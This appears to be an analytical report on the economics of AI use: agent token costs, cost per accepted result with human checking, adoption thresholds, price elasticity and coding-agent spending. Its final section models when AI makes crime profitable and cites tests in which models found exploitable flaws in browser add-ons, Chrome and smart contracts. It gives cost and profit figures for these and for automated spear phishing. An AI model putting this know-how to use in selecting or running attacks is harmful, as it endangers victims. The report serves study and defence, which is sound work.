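An agent that takes 50 steps and picks up 2,000 tokens at each one reads 2.55 million tokens in total, though only 100,000 of them are new, because it rereads the earlier text at every step. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

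Watkins shows how using more AI per job can outweigh price cuts. If the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents but a job now takes 50 units instead of one, the job's cost rises from $1 to $5. That cost is also hard to predict. Watkins cites a finding that the same task could use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another, and that the models' estimates of their own token use were too low.

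Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of using AI. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the hidden intermediate steps account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of the text that reasoning models generate. The extra reasoning improves results only up to a point. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested an agent at different effort settings. Moving from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the agent's success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Moving from high to maximum effort used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable gain, and on tasks that the agent solved at both settings, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much.

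### Do the newest abilities stay out of reach?

Ord is concerned that the gap between what AI agents can do and what is worth paying for may keep growing, because costs rise as a model nears its limit. Ord calls the task length at which a model is cheapest per hour of human work its "sweet spot". xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot but $13 an hour where its performance levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a software engineer costs.

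Epoch's February 2026 reply mainly concerns a companion essay by Ord about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch agrees with Ord that this training works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. But Epoch objects that every model in Ord's cost comparison was state of the art when it came out, so the comparison can't show what the same ability costs a year later. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

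Epoch cautions that developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Such models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. There is probably also a minimum model size for a good general agent.

Both can be right, since Ord measures the cost of an ability when it arrives and Epoch measures how fast that cost then falls. Suppose a new ability costs X times as much as a person when it launches, then gets ten times cheaper each year. Its cost matches the person's after log₁₀ X years. For o3, at $350 an hour against $120, that is about six months. If X also tripled for each year's new abilities, they would take nearly six months longer to become affordable than the previous year's, so a year of frontier progress would reach ordinary buyers over about a year and a half. On these assumptions, the gap that worries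 Ord keeps growing, but every ability still becomes affordable eventually.

This reasoning covers only the cost of running the model. Neither side counts the person who has to check the work.

### What an accepted invoice costs

Let m be the cost of model use per attempt, h the cost of checking it and q the probability that the result is good enough. If the firm tries again after each failure, it needs 1/q attempts on average, so the cost per accepted result is

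(m + h) / q.

Suppose each attempt at an invoice costs $0.40 in model use and $3 in a person's time to check, and half the attempts succeed. Each successful invoice then costs $3.40 / 0.5 = $6.80, more than the clerk's $5. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Model use | Checking | Success rate | Cost per accepted invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | $3.00 | 50% | $6.80 |
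| Model use ten times cheaper | $0.04 | $3.00 | 50% | $6.08 |
| Model use free | $0 | $3.00 | 50% | $6.00 |
| More reliable model | $0.40 | $3.00 | 90% | $3.78 |
| Checking twice as fast | $0.40 | $1.50 | 50% | $3.80 |

Even if tokens were free, the firm would not replace this clerk unless the model's success rate also improved. If token prices fell 13-fold a year and nothing else changed, the full cost would fall by 11% in the first year and by less than 1% in the second. The firm would replace the clerk once the success rate reached 68%, and free tokens would lower that requirement only to 60%.

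Most of the $6.80 here is the cost of checking. Cheaper tokens would reduce the total much more if most of it were the cost of computing, so a forecaster can't predict their effect from the total alone.

The formula holds only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Some invoices, such as illegible scans, may fail every time. A sensible firm would then try AI once and pass the failures to the clerk, at an average cost of 3.40 + 0.5 × 5 = $5.90 per invoice. That is cheaper than retrying but still costs more than the $5 of using the clerk for every invoice. The break-even success rate is again 68%.

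It also assumes that the checker catches every bad invoice. If the checker misses one bad invoice in 50 and each miss costs the firm $50, the cost per accepted invoice rises by about 85 cents at a 50% success rate, but only 10 cents at 90%. A more reliable model therefore saves money on both retries and undetected errors.

Longer reasoning can therefore save money even though it uses more tokens. At the low-effort success rate of 69.7%, an invoice would cost $4.88. If longer reasoning raised the rate to 78.4%, the firm could spend 82 cents on model use, twice as much as before, and the invoice would still cost $4.88. The maximum setting would only raise the cost, because it uses more tokens without adding successes.

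OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, Roytburg reports. In the invoice example, the firm would then not pay for failed attempts, which account for 40 cents of the $6.80. It would still spend $6 on checking.

Success rates on real work are hard to get from benchmarks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen, mainly because the available token counts all came from the summer of 2026. That price also leaves out the cost of human checking.

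To know when AI will become worth using for a task, a user has to track the cost per accepted result, which in practice means running a trial. The user needs to record the model cost of each attempt, how long the check takes, how often the result passes and what missed errors cost. The fixed-quality price is a good substitute only where checking costs almost nothing. If software could check an invoice for one cent, the cost per accepted invoice would be 82 cents, and a tenfold price cut would reduce it to 10 cents. Checking is nearly free for programmers with automated tests and for hackers who learn at once whether a break-in has worked.

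## Has the adoption of AI jumped as its cost fell?

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen several-fold a year since 2023, yet most measures of AI use have risen at a moderate pace. The best candidate for a jump is in coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. Spending on these agents multiplied within months, starting in late 2025, but the models behind them were also improving quickly.

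### Does AI get better at ordinary work all at once?

A firm's cost per accepted result depends on how often AI succeeds, so a sudden improvement in AI could cause sudden adoption even if prices stayed the same. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) looked for sudden improvements in how well AI does office work. They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and kept those where a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They wrote realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks and tested 41 models, with five attempting each example. People with experience in each job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

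The "wave" and the "tide" differ in how strongly success depends on the length of a task. Suppose models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person less than an hour and nearly always fail at longer ones. Each new model pushes that boundary outwards, and workers just beyond it see AI go from useless to reliable in a short time. If success declines only slowly with length, each new model does a little better at everything. To tell the two apart, the group fitted the curve

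ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β log₁₀ T,

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer and T is the time a person needs. The left side is called the log-odds of success. A strongly negative β indicates a wave.

Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27, so making a task ten times longer cuts a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points. They found no sign that the curve was getting steeper. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

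Across all models, 60% of answers were acceptable, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The acceptable share ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in the written parts of installation and repair. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this continues, the best models will succeed at 88% to 97% of such text-based tasks by 2030. The group considers that a fast scenario because it assumes that developers can keep increasing computing power as quickly as before.

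METR's software tests look much more like a wave. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same curve to METR's data, β was −1.08, four times as steep as in the MIT data. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope. The MIT curve could be flatter because workers misjudged how long tasks take, but their estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap.

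The group favors the explanation that METR's tasks have definite answers, such as finding a particular bug, while most office tasks do not. One early mistake can ruin a long programming job, but a long report with a weak paragraph may still be usable. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, since the MIT tasks from computing and mathematical jobs have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the other MIT tasks. Grading may also matter, because someone who reads a short answer about software can't tell whether the code would run.

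One of the MIT results sounds faster than it is. The length of task that the best models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is at the fast end of METR's own estimates. If the log-odds of success rise by δ a year, this doubling time is

0.301 × |β| / δ years,

so a flat curve produces short doubling times from modest progress. The MIT figures imply a δ of about 0.36. With a slope as steep as METR's, the same progress would double the length only every 11 months. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

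### A tide can still cross many thresholds together

Mertens and colleagues conclude that workers and governments will have several years to adapt. This conclusion follows for capability but is less certain for adoption, because a flat curve also means that tasks of very different lengths reach any given standard at about the same time.

In mid-2024 the best models succeeded at 67% of the shortest tasks, which take about six minutes, and 44% of the longest, which take about five days. At the MIT pace of improvement, success on the longest tasks would take about 2.6 years to reach 67%. With METR's slope it would take more than ten. The firm in the invoice example needed a success rate of 68% before AI beat its clerk. If most firms needed a similar rate, then at the MIT pace most office tasks would pass the threshold within a few years of each other, and use could rise much faster than capability.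 In practice, firms differ in how much errors cost them and how much checking they do, which spreads out the dates when AI becomes worth using.

The MIT design also leaves out much of what determines adoption. Every prompt contained all the information the task required, but collecting that information might cost a firm more than doing the task. Models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, and they could not open files, use software or ask a colleague a question, abilities that set agents apart from chatbots. In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

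### What was worth automating in computer vision

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the source of the bakery example, compares costs directly. It estimated that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, assuming each firm built its own system for about $1.8 million and spent another $240,000 a year on maintenance. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. In a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share of pay worth automating rose only to 49%.

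The researchers also simulated the effect of cheaper systems. If costs halved every year from 2022, the work accounting for half of the pay would not be worth automating until 2026, and some tasks would still be cheaper to do by hand in 2042. If costs fell 10% a year, that share would still be below half in 2042. In the fastest case, automation would replace 6% to 8% of vision work in its peak years, compared with the 11% of American private-sector jobs that disappear in an ordinary year.

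These results closely match David's threshold model with a spread of thresholds of about 3.7. If costs halved every year, adoption would then take about 14 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with less than four years if the spread were 1. The spread is so wide because the largest firms may pay thousands of times as much for a task as the smallest.

The study is now mostly of historical interest. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would replace specialised ones, partly because they expected progress in general-purpose models to slow. It has not, and a general-purpose model that accepts photographs may now do some of the inspections that required a custom system in 2022. Their other reason, that outside developers lack the data for some tasks, still has some force. For example, one manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken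 ones, which no outside developer would have had to train on.

The 2024 study assumed that a firm either automated a task completely or left it alone. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) also lets firms automate part of a task. Raising a system from poor to good accuracy is fairly cheap, but the last few percentage points can cost many times as much as the rest. A firm may therefore do best to buy a good system and pay people to handle what it gets wrong. On these assumptions, individual firms would automate 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, 8.4 points through partial automation and 2.4 through full automation. This is lower than the 2024 study's 23%, but the two studies estimate the cost of accuracy differently, so the drop does not mean that automation became less attractive.

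Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, and their figures support this for firms that build systems alone. But if all the firms in an industry group shared one system for each task, the automated share would rise from 10.8% to 96.7%. If the whole economy shared these systems, fully automated tasks would account for 95.8% of the pay, and partial automation would almost disappear.

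Even with partial automation, most users' change would be abrupt. Among industry groups that partly automated a task, the system did 93% of it on average, so the model predicts that most users would go from no automation to nearly complete automation in one step.

The move from 10.8% to 96.7% is the largest jump in any of these studies, but it would require one company to build a system that suits every firm in an industry and persuade them all to buy it. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because they cite a 20% success rate for business software sales attempts and expected some firms to refuse to share their data. In their simulation, substantial automation came within a decade if platforms' reach grew 20% a year, but took decades if it grew 5%.

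### How much more do buyers use when the price falls?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, use is proportional to p^(−ε) and spending to p^(1−ε), where p is the price, so a price cut raises total spending only when ε is greater than 1. Technology executives who predict this outcome often call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the amount burned.

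*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the price elasticity of demand from daily use on OpenRouter, where many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, but it didn't separate the effect of price from that of model quality. When the researchers held quality constant by comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, and adjusted for each host's usual popularity, they got 1.11.

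That figure mostly measures switching between hosts. When a customer moves to a cheaper host, their tokens move too, and total use stays the same. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues therefore infer that the elasticity of the whole market is well below 1.11, at least in the short run. They leave open whether it is higher over several years, since firms need time to find uses for a cheaper tool.

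Lisk (2026) shows how fragile estimates of the response of AI use to price are. The average elasticity on OpenRouter is 0.78 under one assumption about how many potential buyers stay out of the market, and 1.10 under another. After a tenfold price cut, the first estimate implies that use would rise sixfold and spending would fall by 40%, while the second implies that use would rise almost thirteenfold and spending would rise by about a quarter. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report on the same marketplace, describes total demand as inelastic, although some very cheap models led people to use far more tokens. Other models with prices near zero attracted few users because developers found them unreliable.

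As AI costs fell during 2025, the typical model that buyers used on OpenRouter became much more capable, while the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues also cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. If these businesses also paid a steady price per token, their use more than doubled in those six months.

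### Switching models is quick

None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. Much of the growth in their use came from people who were already using AI, so a chart of any one model would exaggerate the growth in adoption. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost exactly as fast as use of the new model rose. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced 3.7 in much the same way, at the same price. Total use stayed close to its trend both times.

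The pattern was different for cheap, fast models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the most capable models when it came out, but its use grew without a visible drop in the use of other models. The only launch that visibly raised total use on OpenRouter was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that several coding tools offered free at first. Price and access changed together, so it is unclear how much users responded to either one.

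MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports from a workshop of economists that new models rarely take their users from rival developers, and that the large fixed costs of AI drive firms' decisions to automate. These findings fit together because changing from one version of a model to the next may take a developer one line of code, while changing how a company processes its invoices involves auditors, staff and other software. A 2026 journal version of the OpenRouter study, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries.

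### How many firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's large, regular survey of American firms, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. In David's model with a spread of 1, that rise implies that the full cost fell by about 23% a year. The price of a fixed level of model performance fell at least fivefold a year over much of the period. Reconciling the two rates would require a spread of about 6, far wider than even in computer vision. A more likely explanation is that token prices were a small part of what kept firms from using AI, and that the cost of fitting it into their work fell much more slowly.

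The reported share of firms using AI rose by more than half in late 2025 because the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including office work such as marketing. A count of firms also does not measure how intensively they use AI. A company where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one whose programmers run agents all day.

In Ramp's payment records, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's business customers, and spend about $7,200 per employee each month, according to Roytburg. Ramp's customers are probably more inclined to use new software than American firms in general, but the data suggest that total spending on AI can rise sharply while most firms' spending barely changes.

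### Were coding agents a jump?

The threshold models would predict a jump in programming first. Automated tests keep the cost of checking low, so the full cost of a result falls almost as fast as token prices. Programmers are expensive everywhere, which brings firms' thresholds closer together, and a programming job is a chain of linked steps that can become worth automating all at once. Programmers also change models quickly. Those on OpenRouter used the most capable models of any group and moved to each new version of Claude Sonnet as soon as it came out.

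Anthropic reported that Claude Code, its coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its general release, and $2.5 billion by February 2026. In November it also cut the price of Opus, its most capable model line, by two-thirds. If the price cut explained all the growth and every customer used Opus, use would have had to rise 7.5-fold for revenue to rise 2.5-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.8. If some customers used other models whose prices had not changed, the average price fell less and the elasticity would have to be higher. Either elasticity would be well above the estimates from OpenRouter.

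Better models probably account for much of the difference. Where tests check the work, doubling the success rate on an existing task only halves its cost, so part of the growth must have come from longer jobs that agents could not finish before and that became affordable in one release. Access also improved as Anthropic and its rivals built agents into the tools programmers already had. By this report's definition, spending on coding agents did jump relative to the price of tokens. Whether it jumped relative to the cost per accepted result is less clear, because nobody measured that cost.

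Employers also pushed staff to use AI more than a comparison of costs would justify. Roytburg writes that in spring 2026 technology workers talked of "tokenmaxxing" and some companies ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code.

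The price cuts of summer 2026 better isolate the effect of price, since the customers already had the agents. Roytburg reports that from the beginning of August to early September the average price per token fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. In August, Ramp's top spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. If their own average price fell by between 22% and 38%, they used 15% to 45% more tokens. That implies an elasticity between about 0.6 and 0.8, at which cheaper tokens reduce total spending. The estimate is rough, because the price and spending figures cover slightly different periods and because some of the price drop came from firms steering staff towards cheaper models.

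OpenAI's finance chief said in September that the company's business revenue had grown 32% between June and July. Roytburg attributes this to OpenAI gaining market share, so part of what looked like new demand was customers leaving a competitor.

| Case | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | quality, at the same price | users switched from the previous version |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | price and speed | more use, little switching |
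| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | price and access | a visible rise in OpenRouter's total |
| Claude Code, winter 2025–26 | quality, price and access | revenue up 2.5-fold in about three months |
| Price cuts, August 2026 | mostly price | more tokens, but less spending by the heaviest users |

The cancelled subscriptions and falling budgets are evidence against calling coding agents a tipping point. Some firms cut back even while tokens were getting cheaper, which would have been hard if they had already rebuilt their work around the agents. But token use among the heaviest spenders probably still rose over the summer, so adoption did not collapse.

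### Can a price cut capture a whole market?

Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, argue that no fall in price is enough unless AI can substitute well for people. In their model a customer divides a budget between work done by AI and work done by people. If p is the price of AI work relative to human work, AI's share of spending is

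r = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − α)/α) × p^(σ − 1) ),

where α is the share AI would have if the two cost the same and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The table shows the result for α = 20%.

| AI's share of spending when its price is | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as a person's | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| a tenth | 7% | 20% | 71% |
| a hundredth | 2% | 20% | 96% |

When σ is below 1, the customer needs both kinds of work and can't replace much of one with the other, so nearly all the money goes to people as AI gets cheaper. Early tractors on corn farms were similar, because a cheaper tractor still couldn't do the weeding. But AI's share of spending can understate its use. At a hundredth of the human price and σ = 0.5, AI gets 2% of the money but does about 71% of the work, counted in units. Token use can therefore rise hugely without AI displacing much spending on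 people.

Narayanan and Pace then let σ rise in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. If computing power grows at a continuous rate of g a year, and σ gains δ for each unit increase in that logarithm, σ reaches 1 after 1/(δg) years. They suggest that g might be about 1 and δ about 0.05, which gives 20 years. This estimate deserves little weight because it assumes that AI starts with no ability to substitute for people. It also takes δ from studies of how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers train it with more computing power, and that relationship may have little to do with how readily customers replace workers with AI.

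The cases support the argument only in part. Coding agents fit it best, since spending rose quickly when the models became able to finish whole jobs and did not keep rising in the same way when tokens merely got cheaper. Spending fell in August 2026, as it would with a σ below 1, but those firms were mostly choosing between models or limiting waste, so the fall is little evidence of how well AI replaces programmers. In computer vision, the main obstacle was high fixed costs, which the argument leaves out. Svanberg and colleagues assumed perfect substitution by comparing systems that were as accurate as the workers, and still found that fixed costs made most of the work not worth automating.

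Adoption may not jump even when AI is a perfect substitute for some workers and has no fixed costs, because wages can adjust. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), firms use no AI until its productivity passes one threshold, and beyond a second threshold it replaces all the workers it can substitute for. Between the two, firms employ both, and those workers' wage equals the price of AI. Each fall in that price lowers the wage too, so the saving from replacing one more worker stays close to zero and AI's share rises gradually. In that range, cheaper AI would lower wages before it suddenly changed who does the work.

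## When does AI make a crime profitable?

A thief deciding whether to attempt a fraud makes much the same calculation as the firm with its invoices. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the amount the thief takes from a victim, c the cost of an attempt, m the cost of turning a success into spendable money, and f the expected penalty per attempt, meaning the chance of punishment times its severity in dollars. The crime pays when

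qV > c + qm + f.

The thief pays the cash-out cost m only after a success, which is why it appears with a q. Dividing by q gives the value of the smallest victim worth attacking:

V* = m + (c + f) / q.

Cheaper AI lowers c and better AI raises q, but neither does much to m or f.

AI errors cost a thief less than they cost a firm, because the thief doesn't have to check the results by hand. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that if 10% of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that the victim's software doesn't have, the thief earns 10% less.

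AI can also become worth using for criminals without creating any new victims. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) estimated that using GPT-4 to exploit publicly known software flaws cost $3.52 per attempt and worked 40% of the time, or $8.80 per success, compared with about $25 for a human expert. A criminal who had already planned the attack would save about $16 by using GPT-4. New harm begins when V* falls below the value of people and firms that were previously unprofitable to attack.

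### Why most people escaped targeted attacks

Mass attacks such as spam cost almost the same however many people they reach, while targeted attacks take effort for every victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses this difference to explain why most internet users come to little harm even when they neglect basic security. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it just broke even, a criminal with the same budget who spends an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach only 386 people. To earn as much, this criminal needs victims who are far richer or far more likely to pay, and has to identify them in advance.

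It is hard for criminals to know who is worth attacking. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers a case where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts. The criminal must then find a visible trait that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else.

AI removes much of the effort per victim. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested spear phishing, fraudulent email written for one particular person, on 101 volunteers. Fully automated messages got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Researching a target and writing the email took a person 34 minutes, or about $4.10 at the minimum wage Herley used, while the AI did both for about 4 cents.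 In 2016, Herley had listed spear phishing among the attacks that could not scale.

Even a hundredfold saving doesn't make personalisation profitable for every fraud. Herley cites an experiment in which personal details raised the response rate 4.5-fold, and calculates that adding them to the spam campaign would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than $0.00002 per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one personalised email at $0.002 to $0.004, at least a hundred times that limit. Personalisation therefore suits schemes that earn far more per message than that campaign did. An automated campaign also has to recover its development costs, and in the 2024 experiment it would need between 2,859 and 54,123 targets to break even, depending on the scenario.

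### Small and obscure targets

Carlini and colleagues describe the economics of hacking with a toy model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack.

The last term is mostly a fixed cost. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular software. Even with an upfront cost of $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims. If AI cuts the fixed cost to a few dollars, a program with a few hundred users becomes worth attacking.

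To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 small add-ons for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Few people had looked for flaws in these add-ons before. The model reported possible flaws in 54 of them. People checked every report and confirmed 19, three of which were serious. Only one developer replied to the researchers' warnings and fixed the problem. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that some infrastructure depends on components that hardly anyone maintains, so an attack on an obscure program can affect many more people than its own users.

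Carlini and colleagues also expect AI to raise the profit per victim. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, demands money from everyone for the same thing. An AI could instead read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to keep private. In 2025 this was mostly too expensive, as their own trials showed:

| What the researchers searched | Cost | What they found |
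|---|---|---|
| 500,000 company emails, conventional tool | $1.50 | about 300 passwords |
| The same emails, cheap language models | $60 to $100 | over 600 passwords |
| The same emails, a stronger model | several thousand dollars | one employee's affair |
| A million random web images | about $10,000 | 12 with private financial details |

The cheap models were worth using only if a password sold for more than 40 cents. Each useful image cost over $800 to find, many times what a criminal could expect to earn from it. If that cost fell tenfold a year, it would be about $8 after two years.

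When they wrote, Carlini and colleagues thought that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular, well-defended software. That changed within about a year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 41 flaws, since repaired, in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Claude Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. Only one other model managed this, on two flaws, and it needed specialised software around it. Lack of ability therefore no longer rules out attacks on large targets, although they may still be expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) warns that even when searching for flaws is cheap, a finished, dependable attack costs more than the tokens.

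### How fast the number of victims can grow

If the number of targets worth more than v dollars is proportional to 1/v, a tenfold fall in V* gives criminals ten times as many targets. For example, if 1,000 targets are worth more than $1,000 each, 10,000 are worth more than $100 each.

More generally, if the number of targets worth more than v is proportional to v^(−a), a tenfold fall in V* multiplies the targets by 10^a. With a = 1.5, there are 32 times as many targets, and harm grows much faster than the cost falls. The exponent a corresponds to the price elasticity of demand for legitimate buyers. Many victims can also become worth attacking at about the same cost, as when thousands of small firms run the same neglected program and have similar sums exposed through it.

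As V* falls, the money stolen grows more slowly than the number of victims. With a = 1, targets between $100 and $1,000 outnumber those between $1,000 and $10,000 by ten to one, but each loses a tenth as much. Each tenfold fall in V* therefore multiplies the number of victims by ten but adds the same dollar amount to the total stolen. A forecast of harm can show a jump if it counts victims and a slow climb if it counts dollars. Losing $300 can hurt a poor household more than losing $3,000 hurts a company, so the dollar total probably understates the harm of reaching more victims.

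Cash-out costs limit this growth. Suppose turning each success into money costs $50, and the rest of V*, (c + f) / q, starts at $950. The table assumes a = 1.

| Cost of attack and penalty per success | Cash-out cost | Smallest worthwhile victim | Number of targets, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $950 | $50 | $1,000 | 1 |
| $95 | $50 | $145 | 6.9 times |
| $9.50 | $50 | $59.50 | 16.8 times |
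| $0 | $50 | $50 | 20 times |

The first tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of profitable targets by almost seven, and the second by only 2.4. After that, even free AI would add few more.

In ordinary bank fraud, Herley argues, cashing out is the bottleneck. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce, so stolen bank logins sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances. If AI doubled the supply of stolen logins but not of mules, criminals would compete for the mules and each login would be worth less. The shortage of mules would act as a brake, as the rising price of computing does in Esposito and Zhang's model.

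### A scan of 2,849 smart contracts

The best measurements of these quantities come from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain (the public ledger behind cryptocurrencies) and pay it out by fixed rules. Anyone can see how much a contract holds, so a thief knows V beforehand. The stolen funds are already in a currency that no bank can take back, so m is close to zero.

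In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a project with Anthropic that measured what a thief would have earned. They began with 9.4 million contracts that people had put on one blockchain in the previous six months. They kept the 2,849 that issued a token, had traded recently, had public code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. None had a known flaw. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, then searched each contract once and tried to steal from it in a simulation. GPT-5 was the cheaper:

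| | GPT-5's scan |
|---|---|
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Flaws found | 2 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Revenue per flaw | $1,847 |
| Profit per flaw | $109 |

The thief would have made $218, a margin of 6%. With a margin that thin, even a small change in cost has a large effect on profit. Xiao and colleagues also found that the number of tokens Claude models needed for a successful attack had fallen by a median of 70.2% over four generations, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many successes as six months earlier. If the whole scan became 3.4 times cheaper, the thief would spend $1,022 and make a profit of $2,672, about twelve times the original. A further 3.4-fold saving would raise profit by only 27%, because the cost would already be a small part of the revenue.

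Two finds are too few to establish a rate. Even if two is the average for a batch this size, a second scan would by chance produce one find or none about 41% of the time, and would then lose money at the original cost. At the lower cost, one typical find would pay for the scan, so it would lose money only when it found nothing, about 14% of the time.

The saving is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues measured it only on successful attacks by Claude models, whereas the $3,476 was spent on GPT-5, nearly all of it on contracts where the model found nothing. They expect the cost of fruitless searches to fall as well, because a thief could skip unpromising contracts and better models would find flaws that GPT-5 missed. However, the $3,476 does not include the labour of building the tool, and a day's pay for one engineer would have wiped out the $218 profit.

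The AI found real flaws in both contracts, though its revenue was simulated. Four days after it found the second flaw, an actual attacker used that flaw to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer emptied the other contract before a thief did and returned the money to its owners. That contract would have yielded about $2,500 on the day of the scan and nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier, so a thief's income also depends on when the scan happens.

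Xiao and colleagues call their wider results a lower bound on the economic harm that AI hacking could cause. But the profit per attempt probably doesn't carry over to other crimes. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, argues that human processes are a security feature that smart contracts give up. Where a bank employee can question or reverse a payment, m is much higher and a margin of $109 disappears.

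### What the 2026 benchmarks add

Later tests produced far larger sums, but on contracts that researchers already knew to be flawed. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts from thefts reported in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview broke into all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Across Anthropic's recent models, the total taken had doubled every 0.7 months. Twelve contracts are weak evidence for a trend, and because Mythos Preview broke into all of them, later models have little room to improve on this set.

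*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts. GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million at an average cost of $2.39 per contract, about $478 in total. No thief could expect that return of 120,000 to one, because the researchers chose contracts that thieves had already robbed and told the agent what kind of flaw to look for and in which part of the code. In the 2025 scan, nearly all the spending went to finding the two flawed contracts among 2,849.

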